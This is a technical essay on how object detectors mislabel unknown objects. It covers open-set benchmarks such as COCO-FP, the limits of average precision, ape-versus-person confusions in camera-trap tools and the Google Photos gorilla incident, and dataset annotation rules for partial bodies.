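*Dropout Sampling* divided objects into known classes, known unknowns (negative examples used in training) and unknown unknowns, which never appear in training. Dhamija and colleagues added "mixed unknowns", a category specific to detection, for unknown objects that appear in training images alongside objects on the class list but have no box. Ammar, Kiselov and colleagues (2024) use plainer names in *Open-set object detection*. Their unlabelled scenario covers unknown objects that are visible in the training images, and their unseen scenario covers those that are absent, such as electric scooters that came onto the roads after a car's detector was trained.

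A common open-set test trains a detector on the 20 VOC classes and treats COCO's other 60 classes as unknown. Ammar and colleagues point out that many VOC photographs contain objects from those 60 classes. The detector has already trained on some of these objects as background, so the test may overstate how well it handles new objects.

OpenImagesRoad is a dataset for testing detectors on unseen objects. It contains 228,153 road images with boxes for 1,120,348 objects. It has 50 known classes and 113 unknown ones, and no image with an unknown object is in the training set. The classes are grouped into broad categories, so researchers can measure how often a detector labels an unknown object as a known class from the same category. One score accepts either "unknown" or a known class from the right category, so "airplane" is acceptable for a helicopter.

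On images that contained only unknown objects, the detector OW-DETR++ scored 37.9 AP on the lenient measure, which did not require the label "unknown", but only 9.0 on the strict measure, which did. It apparently found many of the objects but labeled them as related classes on the list. OpenDet, introduced in *Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection* (2022), scored 45.4 on the strict measure. It trains the network to give objects of the same class very similar features, which leaves gaps between classes for unfamiliar objects. However, it often boxed an unknown object twice, once as "unknown" and once as a listed class.

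Such tests require deciding what counts as an object. *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection* (2022) asks whether a car's tyres are objects. Ammar and colleagues raise the same question about clothes and body parts. They avoid it in OpenImagesRoad by deleting the classes for object parts.

### COCO-FP

Liu and colleagues built COCO-FP to measure false positives on things outside COCO's list. They took the images from ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories that mostly show one main object, and selected them in four steps:

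1. They removed categories that overlap with COCO's. These included duplicates such as bananas, subtypes such as chickens (COCO has "bird") and doubtful cases such as compasses, which resemble clocks. About 600 categories remained.
2. They ran Co-DETR, a transformer detector that scores 64.1 AP on COCO, on 50 random images from each category. They dropped the categories in which it drew few boxes or none.
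3. They ran Co-DETR on all the remaining images and kept those with a box scoring above 0.3. They then checked each image by hand and removed any with a COCO object or with several objects.
4. They kept at most 100 images per category, choosing those with the highest scores. If Co-DETR confused several categories with the same COCO class, they kept the category with the most false positives. Koalas, sea lions and dugongs, for example, often came out as bears, and only the dugongs stayed.

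This left 3,772 images from 50 categories. A perfect COCO detector would draw no boxes on them. Liu and colleagues added them to COCO's 5,000 validation images and measured AP on the combined set. The added images contain no objects to find, so any fall in AP comes from false boxes on them.

| Detector | AP50 on COCO | AP50 on COCO-FP | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | 72.8 | 65.0 | 7.8 |
| YOLOv9-E | 72.8 | 65.7 | 7.1 |
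| RTMDet-X | 70.4 | 63.4 | 7.0 |
| Co-DETR | 81.3 | 76.3 | 5.0 |
| YOLOv5-X | 68.9 | 64.2 | 4.7 |
| RetinaNet | 60.9 | 56.9 | 4.0 |
| YOLOv5-S | 56.8 | 53.5 | 3.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 63.6 | 60.5 | 3.1 |
| DINO | 77.2 | 74.4 | 2.8 |

Every detector scored lower on COCO-FP than on COCO, and a higher COCO score did not guarantee a smaller drop. RTMDet-X beat YOLOv5-X on COCO but fell behind it on COCO-FP. The largest YOLOv5 model lost more points than the smallest. The two-stage detectors lost relatively little, as did DINO, which had the smallest drop and one of the highest scores.

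The drops in AP50 do not measure how often a detector makes such errors in ordinary use. Suppose Co-DETR draws a false box on 100 of 1,000 dugong photographs. The third step keeps only those 100, so an error rate of 10% becomes 100% on the selected images. The selection also raises other detectors' error rates to the extent that they make errors on the same images, but nobody can calculate by how much from the published results. The selection should affect Co-DETR most, yet 13 of the other detectors that Liu and colleagues tested lost more AP50, so the errors are clearly not peculiar to one model.

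COCO-FP gives little information about apes. It names its 50 categories only in a chart, and none of the examples in its text is a primate. If Co-DETR had labelled both gorillas and chimpanzees "person", the fourth step would have kept only one of the two, so the dataset could contain only a small sample of such errors.

### How average precision hides these errors

Ordinary test sets contain few unknown objects that closely resemble a listed class, so they give a detector few chances to make these errors. As Dhamija and colleagues note, the VOC and COCO evaluations also do not separate false positives on unknown objects from those on patches of texture, so a gorilla labelled "person" counts the same as a shadow labelled "person".

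The number of labelled objects in a class makes a large difference too. Suppose that a detector finds 80% of the people and 80% of the bears in a test set, with no false positives. Someone then adds 100 photographs of unknown objects to each class, and the detector gives all of them the wrong name with a higher score than any correct detection. Precision at the last correct detection drops to 8,000/8,100 for people and 40/140 for bears. With the 101-level method, AP changes as follows:

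| Class | Labelled | Found | AP before | AP after | Change in the mean over 80 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| person | 10,000 | 8,000 | 80.2 | 79.2 | −0.01 |
| bear | 50 | 40 | 80.2 | 22.9 | −0.72 |

The detector misclassifies all 100 new objects as people, and its AP for "person" falls by one point. The mean AP over all classes, which most papers report, barely changes. Even the collapse in AP for "bear" lowers the mean by less than a point.

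False positives that score below all the correct detections, like the coat on a hook in the earlier example, also don't affect AP. Liu and colleagues used this to test whether the errors on COCO-FP had high or low scores. When they removed YOLOv9-E's boxes with scores above 0.3 from the added images, the model's AP over all IoU thresholds rose from 50.2 to 54.5, close to the 55.6 it reaches on COCO alone. Boxes scoring above 0.3 therefore caused about four fifths of the drop in AP.

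Liu and colleagues broke down the errors of three detectors with AP scores of 40.1, 52.8 and 55.6 on COCO. Other kinds of error became rarer as AP rose, but false positives on objects outside the class list continued to hurt performance about as much.

Open-set researchers use separate measures. Absolute open-set error is the number of unknown objects that a detector gives a listed name. Wilderness Impact compares false positives on unknown objects, FPᵤ, with all the other detections, which are either true positives, TPₖ, or false positives, FPₖ:

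WI = FPᵤ / (TPₖ + FPₖ)

Adding unknown objects to a test set divides precision by 1 + WI. *Beyond Known Objects* (2026) computes WI at a recall of 0.8, the same recall as in the example above. In that example, WI would be 100/8,000, or 0.0125, for "person" and 100/40, or 2.5, for "bear", while the absolute error is 100 for both. The paper also introduces COCO-Open, a test set of 890 images in which annotators boxed 1,853 unknown objects and 4,943 listed ones.

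Both measures depend on the confidence threshold, which Ammar and colleagues point out can mean different things for different detectors. Neither shows whether a detector noticed an unknown object that it did not misname. Still, dividing the absolute error by the number of gorillas gives a more direct measure than AP of how often a detector labels gorillas as people.

### Adding the confusing names to the prompt

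Users of an open-vocabulary detector can add the missing names to its list, so that a dugong can match "dugong" instead of "bear". Liu and colleagues, who call these detectors "open-set", tried this by adding the names of the 50 COCO-FP categories to the 80 COCO classes in the text prompt.

| Detector | Trained on COCO | COCO, 80 names | COCO, 130 names | COCO-FP, 80 names | COCO-FP, 130 names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
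| YOLO-World-X | no | 62.6 | 62.7 | 57.4 | 58.1 |
| YOLO-World-X | yes | 71.6 | 71.6 | 65.2 | 65.0 |
| Grounding DINO-T | no | 64.4 | 61.4 | 60.3 | 60.2 |
| Grounding DINO-B | yes | 74.2 | 69.5 | 71.0 | 66.9 |

(All values are AP50.)

The extra names raised YOLO-World-X's score on COCO-FP from 57.4 to 58.1 when the model had not been trained on COCO, and lowered the score slightly when it had. Grounding DINO-B's score dropped from 71.0 to 66.9. Liu and colleagues conclude that knowing the confusing categories in advance is not particularly helpful, especially for detectors already trained on the target dataset. But they caution that Grounding DINO can produce anomalous results with the extra names, which users of the software have also reported.

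With the longer prompt, Grounding DINO-B lost 4.7 points on plain COCO, more than on COCO-FP, so the prompt harmed its detection of ordinary listed objects. For Grounding DINO-T, the added images lowered the score by 4.1 points with 80 names and by only 1.2 with 130. The extra names may have prevented many false positives while something else about the long prompt lowered the score. These figures are therefore weak evidence against adding a single name, such as "gorilla", to a short list, but they do show that a user should check whether a longer prompt has affected the classes that worked before.

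### Listed objects in the "unknown" images

Many studies try to reduce these errors with a filter that runs after the detector and rejects detections that look unfamiliar. To test a filter, researchers usually set it to accept 95% of the detections on ordinary test images, then measure the share of detections it accepts on images that supposedly contain only unknown objects. This share is called FPR95, and lower is better. Every accepted detection on the second set of images counts as an error, which is fair only if none of those images contains a listed object.

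Wu and colleagues found that a widely used set of "unknown" images, which should contain no objects from listed classes, does contain some, including cars. They searched its 1,852 images with a detector that recognises over 500 classes and found 220 such objects in 104 images. These made up 12.75% of the objects detected by a model trained on VOC, and 13.77% for a model trained on the driving dataset BDD100K. The test counted correct detections of these objects as errors. Removing the affected images lowered FPR95 by 9.85 percentage points for VOC and 5.58 for BDD100K. The counts are estimates because they come from a detector, but some published filters probably work better than their results suggest.

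Conversely, Wu and colleagues estimate that 8.69% of the ordinary test images from VOC and 16.52% of those from BDD100K contain unknown objects, such as camels and penguins. If the detector labels a camel as a horse and the filter rejects the box, the rejection counts as a mistake. To reach 95% acceptance, researchers then have to loosen the filter, which lets more unknown objects through.

In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) examined the same benchmark and found people and parts of people in its "unknown" images, some labelled and some not. "Person" is a listed class for these detectors, so a correct "person" box on one of these images counted as a false detection. Dining tables caused a similar problem because annotators had labelled the spoons, glasses and food but not the table underneath.

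Montoya and colleagues also found that the benchmark leaves out unknown objects for which the detector draws no box. A filter works only on boxes that the detector has drawn. Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K drew no box above its threshold on 59% of the "unknown" images from Open Images, so the published filter scores for that test are based on the other 41%.

### Similar and dissimilar objects

Both groups built cleaner tests that separate unknown objects by how much they resemble the listed classes. Wu and colleagues collected 1,000 images of similar objects and 1,000 of dissimilar objects or plain backgrounds. At a threshold of 0.25, a YOLOv10 model trained on VOC made 946 false detections on the first set and 440 on the second. The difference was small for a model trained on BDD100K, with 701 and 666. (Training on similar objects as background reduced all four counts.)

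These counts probably understate the problem. Wu and colleagues tried to keep listed objects out by removing every image in which another detector, YOLOE, predicted a listed class. This removed images of real cars and people, but also any image in which YOLOE mistook an unlisted object for a listed one. The procedure therefore discarded some of the images most likely to fool a detector, whereas COCO-FP's images were chosen because they had fooled one.

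Montoya and colleagues sorted 7,767 images into near, far and farther sets. They removed images that contained objects on the class list, first by checking the labels and then by hand. For detectors trained on VOC, the near set includes foxes, bears, leopards and zebras, which resemble the dogs, cats and horses on the VOC list. It also includes laptops and beds, which resemble the listed televisions and sofas. The far set has objects without a close match on the VOC list. The farther set is for detectors trained on BDD100K, whose road scenes have little in common with the test images.

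The tests covered Faster R-CNN, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR with a range of filters. Because the sets differed in size, they were compared by the share of labelled unknown objects that were given a listed name. This share was highest for near objects and lowest for farther ones. The systems ignored most unknown objects. Near objects were the easiest to find and flag as unknown, but the filters identified only about 14% of them. In the farther set, filters that use only the detector's outputs identified about 3% of the objects, and those that use its internal features identified about 9%.

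Similarity thus makes a detector more likely both to detect an unknown object and to mislabel it. A detector learns to pick out regions that resemble its labelled objects, so it draws a box around a fox for much the same reason that it labels the fox "dog". The comparison between near and far objects is more reliable than the comparison with the farther set, because it uses the same trained detectors on both sets. The comparison with the farther set changes the training data and the class list as well as the similarity.

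By this pattern, a gorilla should be at high risk of getting a "person" box, because it resembles a person more closely than most unknown objects do. Confusion between people and other primates needs separate evidence, though, because Montoya and colleagues name near counterparts only for the VOC classes television, dog, cat, horse, cow and couch, and not for "person".

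## Confusions between people and other primates

A system's class list determines whether it can mistake an ape for a person, a person for an ape, or both. COCO has a "person" class but no "gorilla" class, so a detector trained on it can label a gorilla "person" but cannot label a person "gorilla". It can still miss the person or choose another listed class, such as "bear". An image classifier with both classes can make either error.

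The two kinds of error also have separate rates. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 people and 50 gorillas, and a system labels five of the gorillas "person" and one of the people "gorilla". It mislabels 10% of the gorillas and 0.1% of the people. Neither rate can be worked out from its overall accuracy, which is 99.4%. Labelling the one person "gorilla" may well be the most serious of the six errors.

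### How MegaDetector's classes grew

Much of the evidence on apes comes from camera traps, which are cameras left in the wild that take pictures when they sense heat or motion. About 70% of these pictures are empty, and sorting them takes biologists a lot of time. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) describes an early version of MegaDetector, which detects animals without identifying their species.

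Earlier species classifiers worked poorly at new sites and could not recognise species missing from their training images. Beery and colleagues therefore used one detector to find animals anywhere in the world and a classifier, trained for each project, to name the species in the detector's boxes. The detector also found species that were not in its training images. In six regions of Idaho, its average precision for animals ranged from 0.885 to 0.988, and its false positives included branches and rocks.

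Later versions added people and vehicles, which many projects want to set aside or handle separately. MegaDetector's user guide gives the history:

| Version | Released | Classes | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2018 | animal | first release |
| 3 | May 2019 | animal, human | more training data |
| 4.1 | April 2020 | animal, human, vehicle | more images of people, by day and night |
| 5 | June 2022 | the same three | YOLOv5 replaced Faster R-CNN |
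| 1000 | July 2025 | the same three | five new models |

The developers called the human class "preliminary" when they introduced it, and warned that they had far better training data for animals than for people.

When a baboon has a bounding box in MegaDetector's training data, the target is "animal" and the "person" score should be zero. COCO has no label that covers apes, so the few gorillas it probably contains count only as background. COCO's ten animal classes don't make up for this, because each has its own output and the labels don't show what a zebra and a cat have in common. MegaDetector has one class for all animals, so an ape species it wasn't trained on can score high for "animal" by resembling any animal it was trained on.

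In the softmax example from the previous section, the gorilla's region had logits of 4 for "person", 2 for "bear" and 1 for background, which gave "person" a probability of 0.84. If "animal" replaces "bear" and training has raised its logit to 6, "animal" gets 0.88 and "person" drops to 0.12, even though the "person" logit is still 4. The 6 is an assumption, and an ape that stands upright or is half hidden by leaves might produce a much lower "animal" logit.

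### Apes and monkeys detected as people

Person detectors in the field sometimes mistake monkeys for people. In 2024, a camera at the Lajuma research centre in South Africa photographed distant monkeys because its detector, which had no class for monkeys, classified them as people. The camera's developer was relying on this error to collect images for a model that would recognise monkeys. The case does not show how often the error occurs.

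Published evaluations of MegaDetector give overall rates for people and animals. The user guide lists one by Fennell and colleagues (2022), who measured 99% precision at 95% recall for people. Mitterwallner and colleagues (2023) found that the detector recognised 93.8% of people and 96% of animals at a threshold of 0.95. Both studies used version 4.

A detector can have high precision for people and still have a high error rate on apes. If 1,000 people pass a camera and the detector finds 950 of them, a precision of 99% allows about ten false "human" detections. If ten chimpanzees also passed, the detector could label all of them "human" and its precision would still be about 99%. The error cannot occur at a site without apes. The user guide lists reptiles and animals on the surface of water among MegaDetector's weak points, but not primates, which is only weak evidence that it handles primates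 well.

Systems that identify species often depend on MegaDetector's initial labels. *DeepForestVisionV2* (Magaldi, d'Audiffret and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system for African tropical forests. MegaDetector runs first on each photograph or sampled video frame. If it detects a person or a vehicle, the system keeps that label. Only boxes labelled "animal" go to a classifier that distinguishes 61 kinds of animal, including gorillas and chimpanzees.

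If MegaDetector boxes a chimpanzee as a person, the chimpanzee never reaches the classifier that could name it correctly. A person boxed as an animal goes to a classifier trained to name animals, which might label the person an ape.

On validation images, the classifier recognised 67% of gorillas with a precision of 0.91, and 84% of chimpanzees with a precision of 0.67. Given the number of images in each class, this means it misclassified about 435 of 1,319 gorillas and wrongly classified about 340 images as chimpanzees. Some of the misclassified gorillas may be among those 340 images, but precision and recall do not show which classes the classifier confused with each other. A confusion matrix, a table that counts every combination of true and predicted class, would show this.

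These figures also exclude apes detected as people. The validation images are crops that MegaDetector had already boxed as animals, so they could not include an ape boxed only as a person. In their tests on whole videos, Magaldi and colleagues left out "human" and blank items because they were comparing two versions of the classifier, and both versions take these labels from MegaDetector. This was reasonable for their comparison, but it also left out any apes that MegaDetector had labelled "human".

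The original DeepForestVision has the same two-step design. *Turning camera-trap overload into actionable wildlife monitoring in African rainforests* (2026), a summary by its developers in The Applied Ecologist, gives an accuracy of 98.9% on about 700,000 photographs from Lopé National Park in Gabon. It does not break down the errors, about 7,700 photographs, by type. SpeciesNet, a classifier for about 2,000 species that also works with MegaDetector, was less accurate than DeepForestVision on videos from Kibale National Park in Uganda, but that comparison also covers only overall accuracy.

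The missing counts matter to people who use these systems. The DeepForestVision paper suggests using "human" detections to plan patrols and to measure human pressure on protected areas. A chimpanzee labelled "human" would add a false sign of human activity and remove a record of an endangered animal. The same error could also prevent an alarm from reaching farmers at the edge of a park, where chimpanzees feed in maize fields.

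Magaldi and colleagues tested the original and new versions of the detector on 146 park-edge videos, 96 of primates and 50 of goats. The original had no goat class and labelled 11 of the 50 goat videos as primates. The new version had a goat class and made no such errors, though it missed five primate videos, compared with three for the original. It also had many other new classes, so the goat class may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the result supports the idea that a detector can label an animal as a primate when it has no class for that animal.

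In *Deep in the Jungle*, Raynes, Brookes and colleagues (2026) ran MegaDetector on 220 videos of wild chimpanzees from 65 places in Taï National Park, Côte d'Ivoire. They wanted to automate population estimates, which require the distance from each animal to the camera. Missed detections were one of the main limits on accuracy. If the software kept only "animal" boxes, a chimpanzee boxed as a person would be left out of the estimate, just like one that had no box.

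Their videos could be used to test for these confusions directly. The researchers also filmed a surveyor at every camera location, standing at known distances of up to 15 metres, to calibrate the distance estimates. Running a detector on the chimpanzee and surveyor videos would show how often it labels chimpanzees as people and people as animals, with the same cameras and forest background. The errors should be counted separately for each distance, because a distant ape has fewer visible details that distinguish it from a person.

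### Google Photos and the label "gorilla"

The best-known error in the other direction came from the image classifier in Google Photos, an app released in May 2015 that labelled users' pictures so that they could search them by subject. New York magazine's *Google Removed Gorillas From Search to Fix Racist Algorithm* (2018) records that on 29 June 2015 the software developer Jacky Alciné reported on Twitter that the app had labelled photos of him and a friend, who are both Black, "gorillas".

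People have used comparisons with apes to degrade Black people for centuries, and here a widely used product applied one automatically to someone's personal photos. Eight years later, Alciné said he would never trust such technology again.

Google said it was "appalled and genuinely sorry", stopped applying the label to groups of photos and promised longer-term fixes. Wired's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) reports a later test in which journalists searched a collection of 40,000 images with many animals. The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023) reports another test, using 44 images of people, animals and everyday objects.

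| Search word | Wired, 2018 | The New York Times, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| gorilla | no results | no results |
| chimpanzee | no results | no results |
| monkey | no results | no results |
| baboon | found | no results |
| orangutan | found | no results |
| gibbon, marmoset | found | not reported |
| lemur | not reported | found |

In 2018, Google confirmed that it had blocked "gorilla" after Alciné's report and was also blocking "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey". Users could still find capuchin and colobus monkeys by leaving out the word "monkey". By 2023, the block had apparently widened. A Google spokesman told The New York Times that the company had prevented the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape, because the benefit did not outweigh the risk of harm.

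Apple Photos also failed to find most primates in the 2023 test, and Apple declined to explain why. Its search for "gorilla" did return a picture of a roll of Gorilla Tape with the word printed on it. Amazon's app returned results for "gorilla" but mixed in other primates, and Microsoft's OneDrive found no animals.

No later test of the primate block seems to have appeared, so its status in late 2026 is uncertain. Google Photos still seems to block other words. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) describes a user's complaint that searches for "weed", "cannabis" and "marijuana" returned nothing, while "hemp" returned the same kind of pictures.

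### Explanations for the Google error

Google's public response in 2015 was mostly about remedies. According to PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas*, an executive promised to work on words to treat carefully in photos of people and on "better recognition of dark-skinned faces". The promise suggests that Google saw a weakness in how the system recognised dark-skinned people, but does not explain its cause.

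Two former Google employees who had worked on the technology gave The New York Times a more specific explanation. They said that the training images included too few photos of Black people, and that Google had asked too few employees to try the feature before its release. PetaPixel attributes the explanation about training data to Google itself, but the newspaper report it summarises attributes it only to the former employees.

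A shortage of photos could produce the error even if every label is correct. Suppose a network's features fail to separate 900 photos of gorillas from 100 photos of people who rarely appear in the training set. The loss is then lowest when the network gives each of the 1,000 photos a "gorilla" score of 0.9. Adding more photos of these people changes the ratio and also increases how much the network can reduce its loss by learning features that separate the two groups.

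This makes the former employees' account plausible, but confirming it would require access to Google's training images and the model. The New York Times also suggests that errors can reflect racist attitudes among the people who encode the data. The former employees instead described a gap in the image collection that nobody noticed in time.

Collecting data to fill such a gap can also cause harm. In 2019, Google tried to add more people with dark skin to the data for a facial-recognition feature on Android phones. Its contractors reportedly targeted homeless people and students for face scans. Google executives called this "very disturbing".

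### What removing a label changes

Blocking a word changes what an app displays but not the model's weights. For a photo of a person, a simplified classifier with three outputs might give "gorilla" 0.6, "person" 0.3 and "forest" 0.1. A filter that hides the word "gorilla" prevents the insult from reaching the user, but the network still computes 0.6 for that photo and similar ones. Any other feature that uses the same network can repeat the error.

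Deleting the "gorilla" output altogether can cause the opposite error, labelling a gorilla as a person. Suppose the same classifier gives a photo of a real gorilla 0.90 for "gorilla", 0.06 for "person" and 0.04 for "forest". Without the "gorilla" output, softmax divides the probability between the other two, and "person" rises to 0.06 / 0.10, or 0.6. COCO detectors can make the same error because they also have no "gorilla" output.

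Google appears to have only hidden the word "gorilla" in its products. Wired uploaded 20 photos of chimpanzees and gorillas and could still find some of them by searching for "forest", "jungle" or "zoo". It also reported that Google let some of its other publicly available machine-learning systems detect gorillas. In 2023, journalists showed a gorilla to Google Lens, a tool that searches the web with a photo. Lens did not name the animal, but it returned similar pictures of other gorillas, so it could evidently recognize gorillas by their appearance.

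As long as the block keeps the app from returning any primates, users cannot check whether it has become better at telling primates from people. Google said in 2023 that it had improved its technology by working with experts and diversifying its image datasets. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer vision researcher at Rice University, speculated that Google and Apple might by then be able to tell primates from people but did not want to risk another mistake.

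There is still a serious argument for keeping the block. Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the incident, supported removing the gorilla label "at least for a while". She reasoned that people rarely need to label a gorilla, and that the harm of repeating a racist stereotype outweighed that need.

Her argument can be put as a rule for choosing a threshold. Let *p* be the probability that a photo really shows a gorilla, *b* the benefit of a correct label and *h* the harm of labelling a person "gorilla". Showing the label is worthwhile only if *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*h*, which means

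*p* > *h* / (*h* + *b*)

If the harm is 10,000 times the benefit, *p* must be above 0.9999. Few classifiers have scores that are reliable at that level. Magaldi and colleagues found that DeepForestVisionV2's confidence differed from its accuracy by 17 percentage points on average, though mostly because its confidence was too low. They advise against reading its scores as probabilities.

Even a tiny error rate matters when there are so many photos. Google Photos had 500 million users in 2018. If each had 1,000 photos and the app mislabelled one photo in a billion, it would mislabel 500 photos. A company that treats a single such label as unacceptable may therefore have to keep the block even after the model improves greatly.

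A narrower rule would hide the label "gorilla" only in photos that contain people, which is close to Google's 2015 promise to take care with words in photos of people. Users could then find their zoo pictures again. But the system would have to recognise that a person is there, so the rule could fail for the same people whom the classifier had mislabelled. A separate person detector would help only if it did not fail on the same photos.

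### Facebook's "Primates" prompt

In September 2021, Facebook apologised for a prompt that asked viewers whether they wanted to "keep seeing videos about Primates". The prompt appeared with a video of Black men that the Daily Mail had uploaded in June 2020, according to NPR's *Facebook Apologizes After Its AI Labels Black Men As 'Primates'* (2021). The video, which had nothing to do with animals, showed a white man apparently calling the police on a group of Black men celebrating a birthday, then unrelated footage of police arresting a Black tenant at his home.

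Darci Groves, a former Facebook employee, made the error public after a friend saw the prompt. Facebook called it an "unacceptable error", disabled the topic recommendation feature and said it was investigating the cause. By then, the video had been online for more than a year.

The system was a recommender, which chooses what to offer viewers next. It attached a topic to the whole video and did not draw boxes around people. An image model may have supplied the topic after misclassifying the men, but recommenders can also use text and viewing habits. Whatever the cause, the error insulted the men in the video and Black viewers. Facebook had not announced a cause when NPR reported the story, so the case is weaker evidence about image recognition than the Google one.

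Facebook went further than blocking a word and turned off the whole feature. That also stopped other bad recommendations, but it too changed only what users saw. If an image model had supplied the topic, disabling the prompt would not have corrected that model.

### Whether the "person" class covers everyone

These incidents raise the question of whether a detector finds all people equally well. A security camera or a car that fails to detect a person can be dangerous even if it never displays an offensive label.

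Google's Nest home-security camera mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing, a person familiar with the incident who worked at Google at the time told The New York Times. The camera was meant to tell familiar people from unfamiliar ones. Google fixed the problem before customers could use the product, the person said. It is unclear whether a detector or a later classifier made the error. The same article mentions HP webcams whose face tracking could not detect some people with dark skin.

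COCO's class list cannot show whether a detector misses some groups of people more often than others, because everyone has the same label, "person". Overall recall can also hide the difference. If a detector finds 80% of most groups but only 60% of a group that makes up 5% of the people in the test set, its overall recall is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.79. The detector is twice as likely to miss members of that group, but this lowers overall recall by only one percentage point.

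A useful test therefore needs skin-tone labels for the people in its images and has to report recall for each group at the threshold the product uses. It should compare people of similar size, visibility and lighting, since small, hidden or poorly lit people are harder to detect whatever their skin tone. To catch errors like those of Google and Nest, it would also have to record which labels the system gave the people it missed, because recall is the same whether a person is labelled "animal" or gets no box.

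## Hands, partial bodies and unusual positions

Whether a detector learns to count a hand at the edge of a photograph as a person depends on the instructions its annotators followed. The same is true of legs under a table, a reflection in a mirror, a statue and a photograph of someone on a wall. Dataset designers have made different choices about these cases, and some seem to have let annotators decide.

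### Written rules for partial bodies

*Data Sets and Crowdsourcing*, a set of lecture slides by Hays, reproduces Pascal VOC's 2011 annotation guidelines, which are unusually explicit. Annotators skip an object if it is very small, or if so little of it is visible (less than 10–20%) that they can't be sure of its class. They don't box a lone tyre, which could belong to a car or a truck, but they do box feet and faces as "person", on the grounds that these can only belong to a person. The box covers only the visible part, and annotators mark the object as truncated if more than 15–20% of it lies outside the box.

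The guidelines don't mention lone hands, but the same reasoning covers them. PASCAL VOC (2007) also ran a side contest in which entrants had to find the head, hands and feet of each labelled person, so the organisers treated a hand as part of a person. The reasoning has a gap, because apes also have feet, faces and hands, and VOC's 20 classes don't include apes.

In *Microsoft COCO*, Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) expected classes for faces, hands and wheels to be useful, but they limited their classes to whole objects. The paper describes the labelling procedure in detail but seems to contain no rule for a lone hand, so the paid online workers who labelled the images had to decide whether to count one as a person.

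The first step of that procedure favoured inclusion. Eight workers looked at each image, and a class counted as present if any of them marked it. If each worker independently had a 30% chance of counting a lone hand as a person, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%. The final share of lone hands labelled as people would be lower, because the worker who later outlined the object could report that no person was there.

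Open Images has separate classes for body parts, including hands, arms, faces and noses. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (Kuznetsova, Rom and colleagues, 2018) defines a perfect box as the smallest one that contains all visible parts of the object. It reports that in some parts of the world annotators took "human hand" to include the whole arm. If the box for a hand is 60 by 60 pixels and the box for the whole arm, including the hand, is 60 by 240, their IoU is 3,600 / 14,400, or 0.25, which is too low to count as a match at the usual threshold of 0.5. To prevent such differences, annotators saw examples of correct boxes and common mistakes before each session.

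Body parts are so numerous that Open Images has boxes for them on only 95,335 of its 1,743,042 boxed training images (5.5%). The dataset includes a list of these images, and a user who ignores it will train the detector to treat many unboxed hands as background. If hands are equally common and look alike in images with and without body-part boxes, the *k*/*n* rule gives a best "human hand" score of about 0.055, far below an ordinary threshold.

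Pedestrian datasets also differ in how they label people who are only partly visible. In *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018), which covers street scenes from 31 European cities, annotators estimated a person's full outline if another object hid part of it, but boxed only the visible part if the edge of the image cut the person off. They also recorded how much was missing. *WiderPerson* (2019) has a separate class for partially visible people. Under UT Austin's *Guidelines* for annotators, an object gets no box if less than half of it is inside the image.

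### One hand under each rule

The example is a photograph of a desk, with a hand and wrist entering from the bottom edge and the rest of the person out of view. For the pedestrian datasets, the scene is a street instead. The last column shows how the label affects the "person" score of similar hands.

| Rules | Label for the hand | Effect on the "person" score |
|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | "person", truncated | raises it |
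| COCO | "person" or no box, depending on the workers | raises or lowers it |
| Open Images, with body-part boxes | "human hand", truncated | lowers it, unless the hand also has a "person" box |
| EuroCity Persons | pedestrian, mostly truncated | raises it, if training includes such boxes |
| WiderPerson | partially visible person | raises it, if the user merges this class with "person" |
| UT Austin | no box | lowers it, unless the software ignores the region |

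It is uncertain how Open Images treats a lone hand, because one region can have two labels. Kuznetsova and colleagues report that people and their body parts are the classes that most often appear together. A "person" box would depend on an annotator first confirming that the image contained a person, and the published rules don't make clear whether a hand is enough.

Suppose the box around a fully visible zoo visitor is 100 by 200 pixels and one of their hands is 20 pixels square. A candidate box that fits the hand has an IoU of 400 / 20,000, or 0.02, with the visitor's box. RetinaNet's training treats this candidate as background, although under VOC's rules annotators would label an identical hand as a person if the rest of the body were outside the frame.

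Two detectors can learn different things about hands from the same boxes, depending on which candidates they train on. If a detector trains on 100 lone hands boxed as "person" and 900 similar hands that count as background because each is only part of a visible person, the best score it can give every hand is 0.1. It could do better if it used the surroundings to tell the two groups apart. Fast R-CNN leaves out candidates whose IoU with every labelled box is below 0.1, so only the 100 boxed hands would count and the best score would be 1.

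Detectors sometimes mistake hands for whole people. Yan, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested their error-analysis tool, VISLIX, by grouping a person detector's errors into 24 sets of similar cases. In one set, mostly from dimly lit rooms, the detector had boxed hands, other body parts, scarves and clothing as complete people. The descriptions of at least five other sets also mention body parts detected as people.

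Language models wrote these descriptions. Experts checked the tool's descriptions for four detectors. They agreed with 65% and disagreed with 14%. The detectors' errors also include cases where a detector found a labelled person but its box covered too little of them to count as a match.

### Reflections, statues and photographs

The rules differ even more for images of people than for parts of people.

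| Dataset | Reflection | Photograph or poster | Statue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | "person" if in a mirror | "person" if photorealistic | no explicit rule |
| COCO | no explicit rule | no explicit rule | no explicit rule |
| Open Images | no explicit rule | boxed, marked as a depiction | boxed, marked as a depiction |
| CityPersons | ignored region | ignored region | ignored region |
| EuroCity Persons | separate class | separate class | no explicit rule |

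VOC's annotators labelled people in mirrors but treated reflections on a window as blocking the view of what was behind it. The labelling guidelines of CAM2, a project at Purdue University, use the same wording for windows, mirrors and pictures, so VOC's choices have spread to at least one other project.

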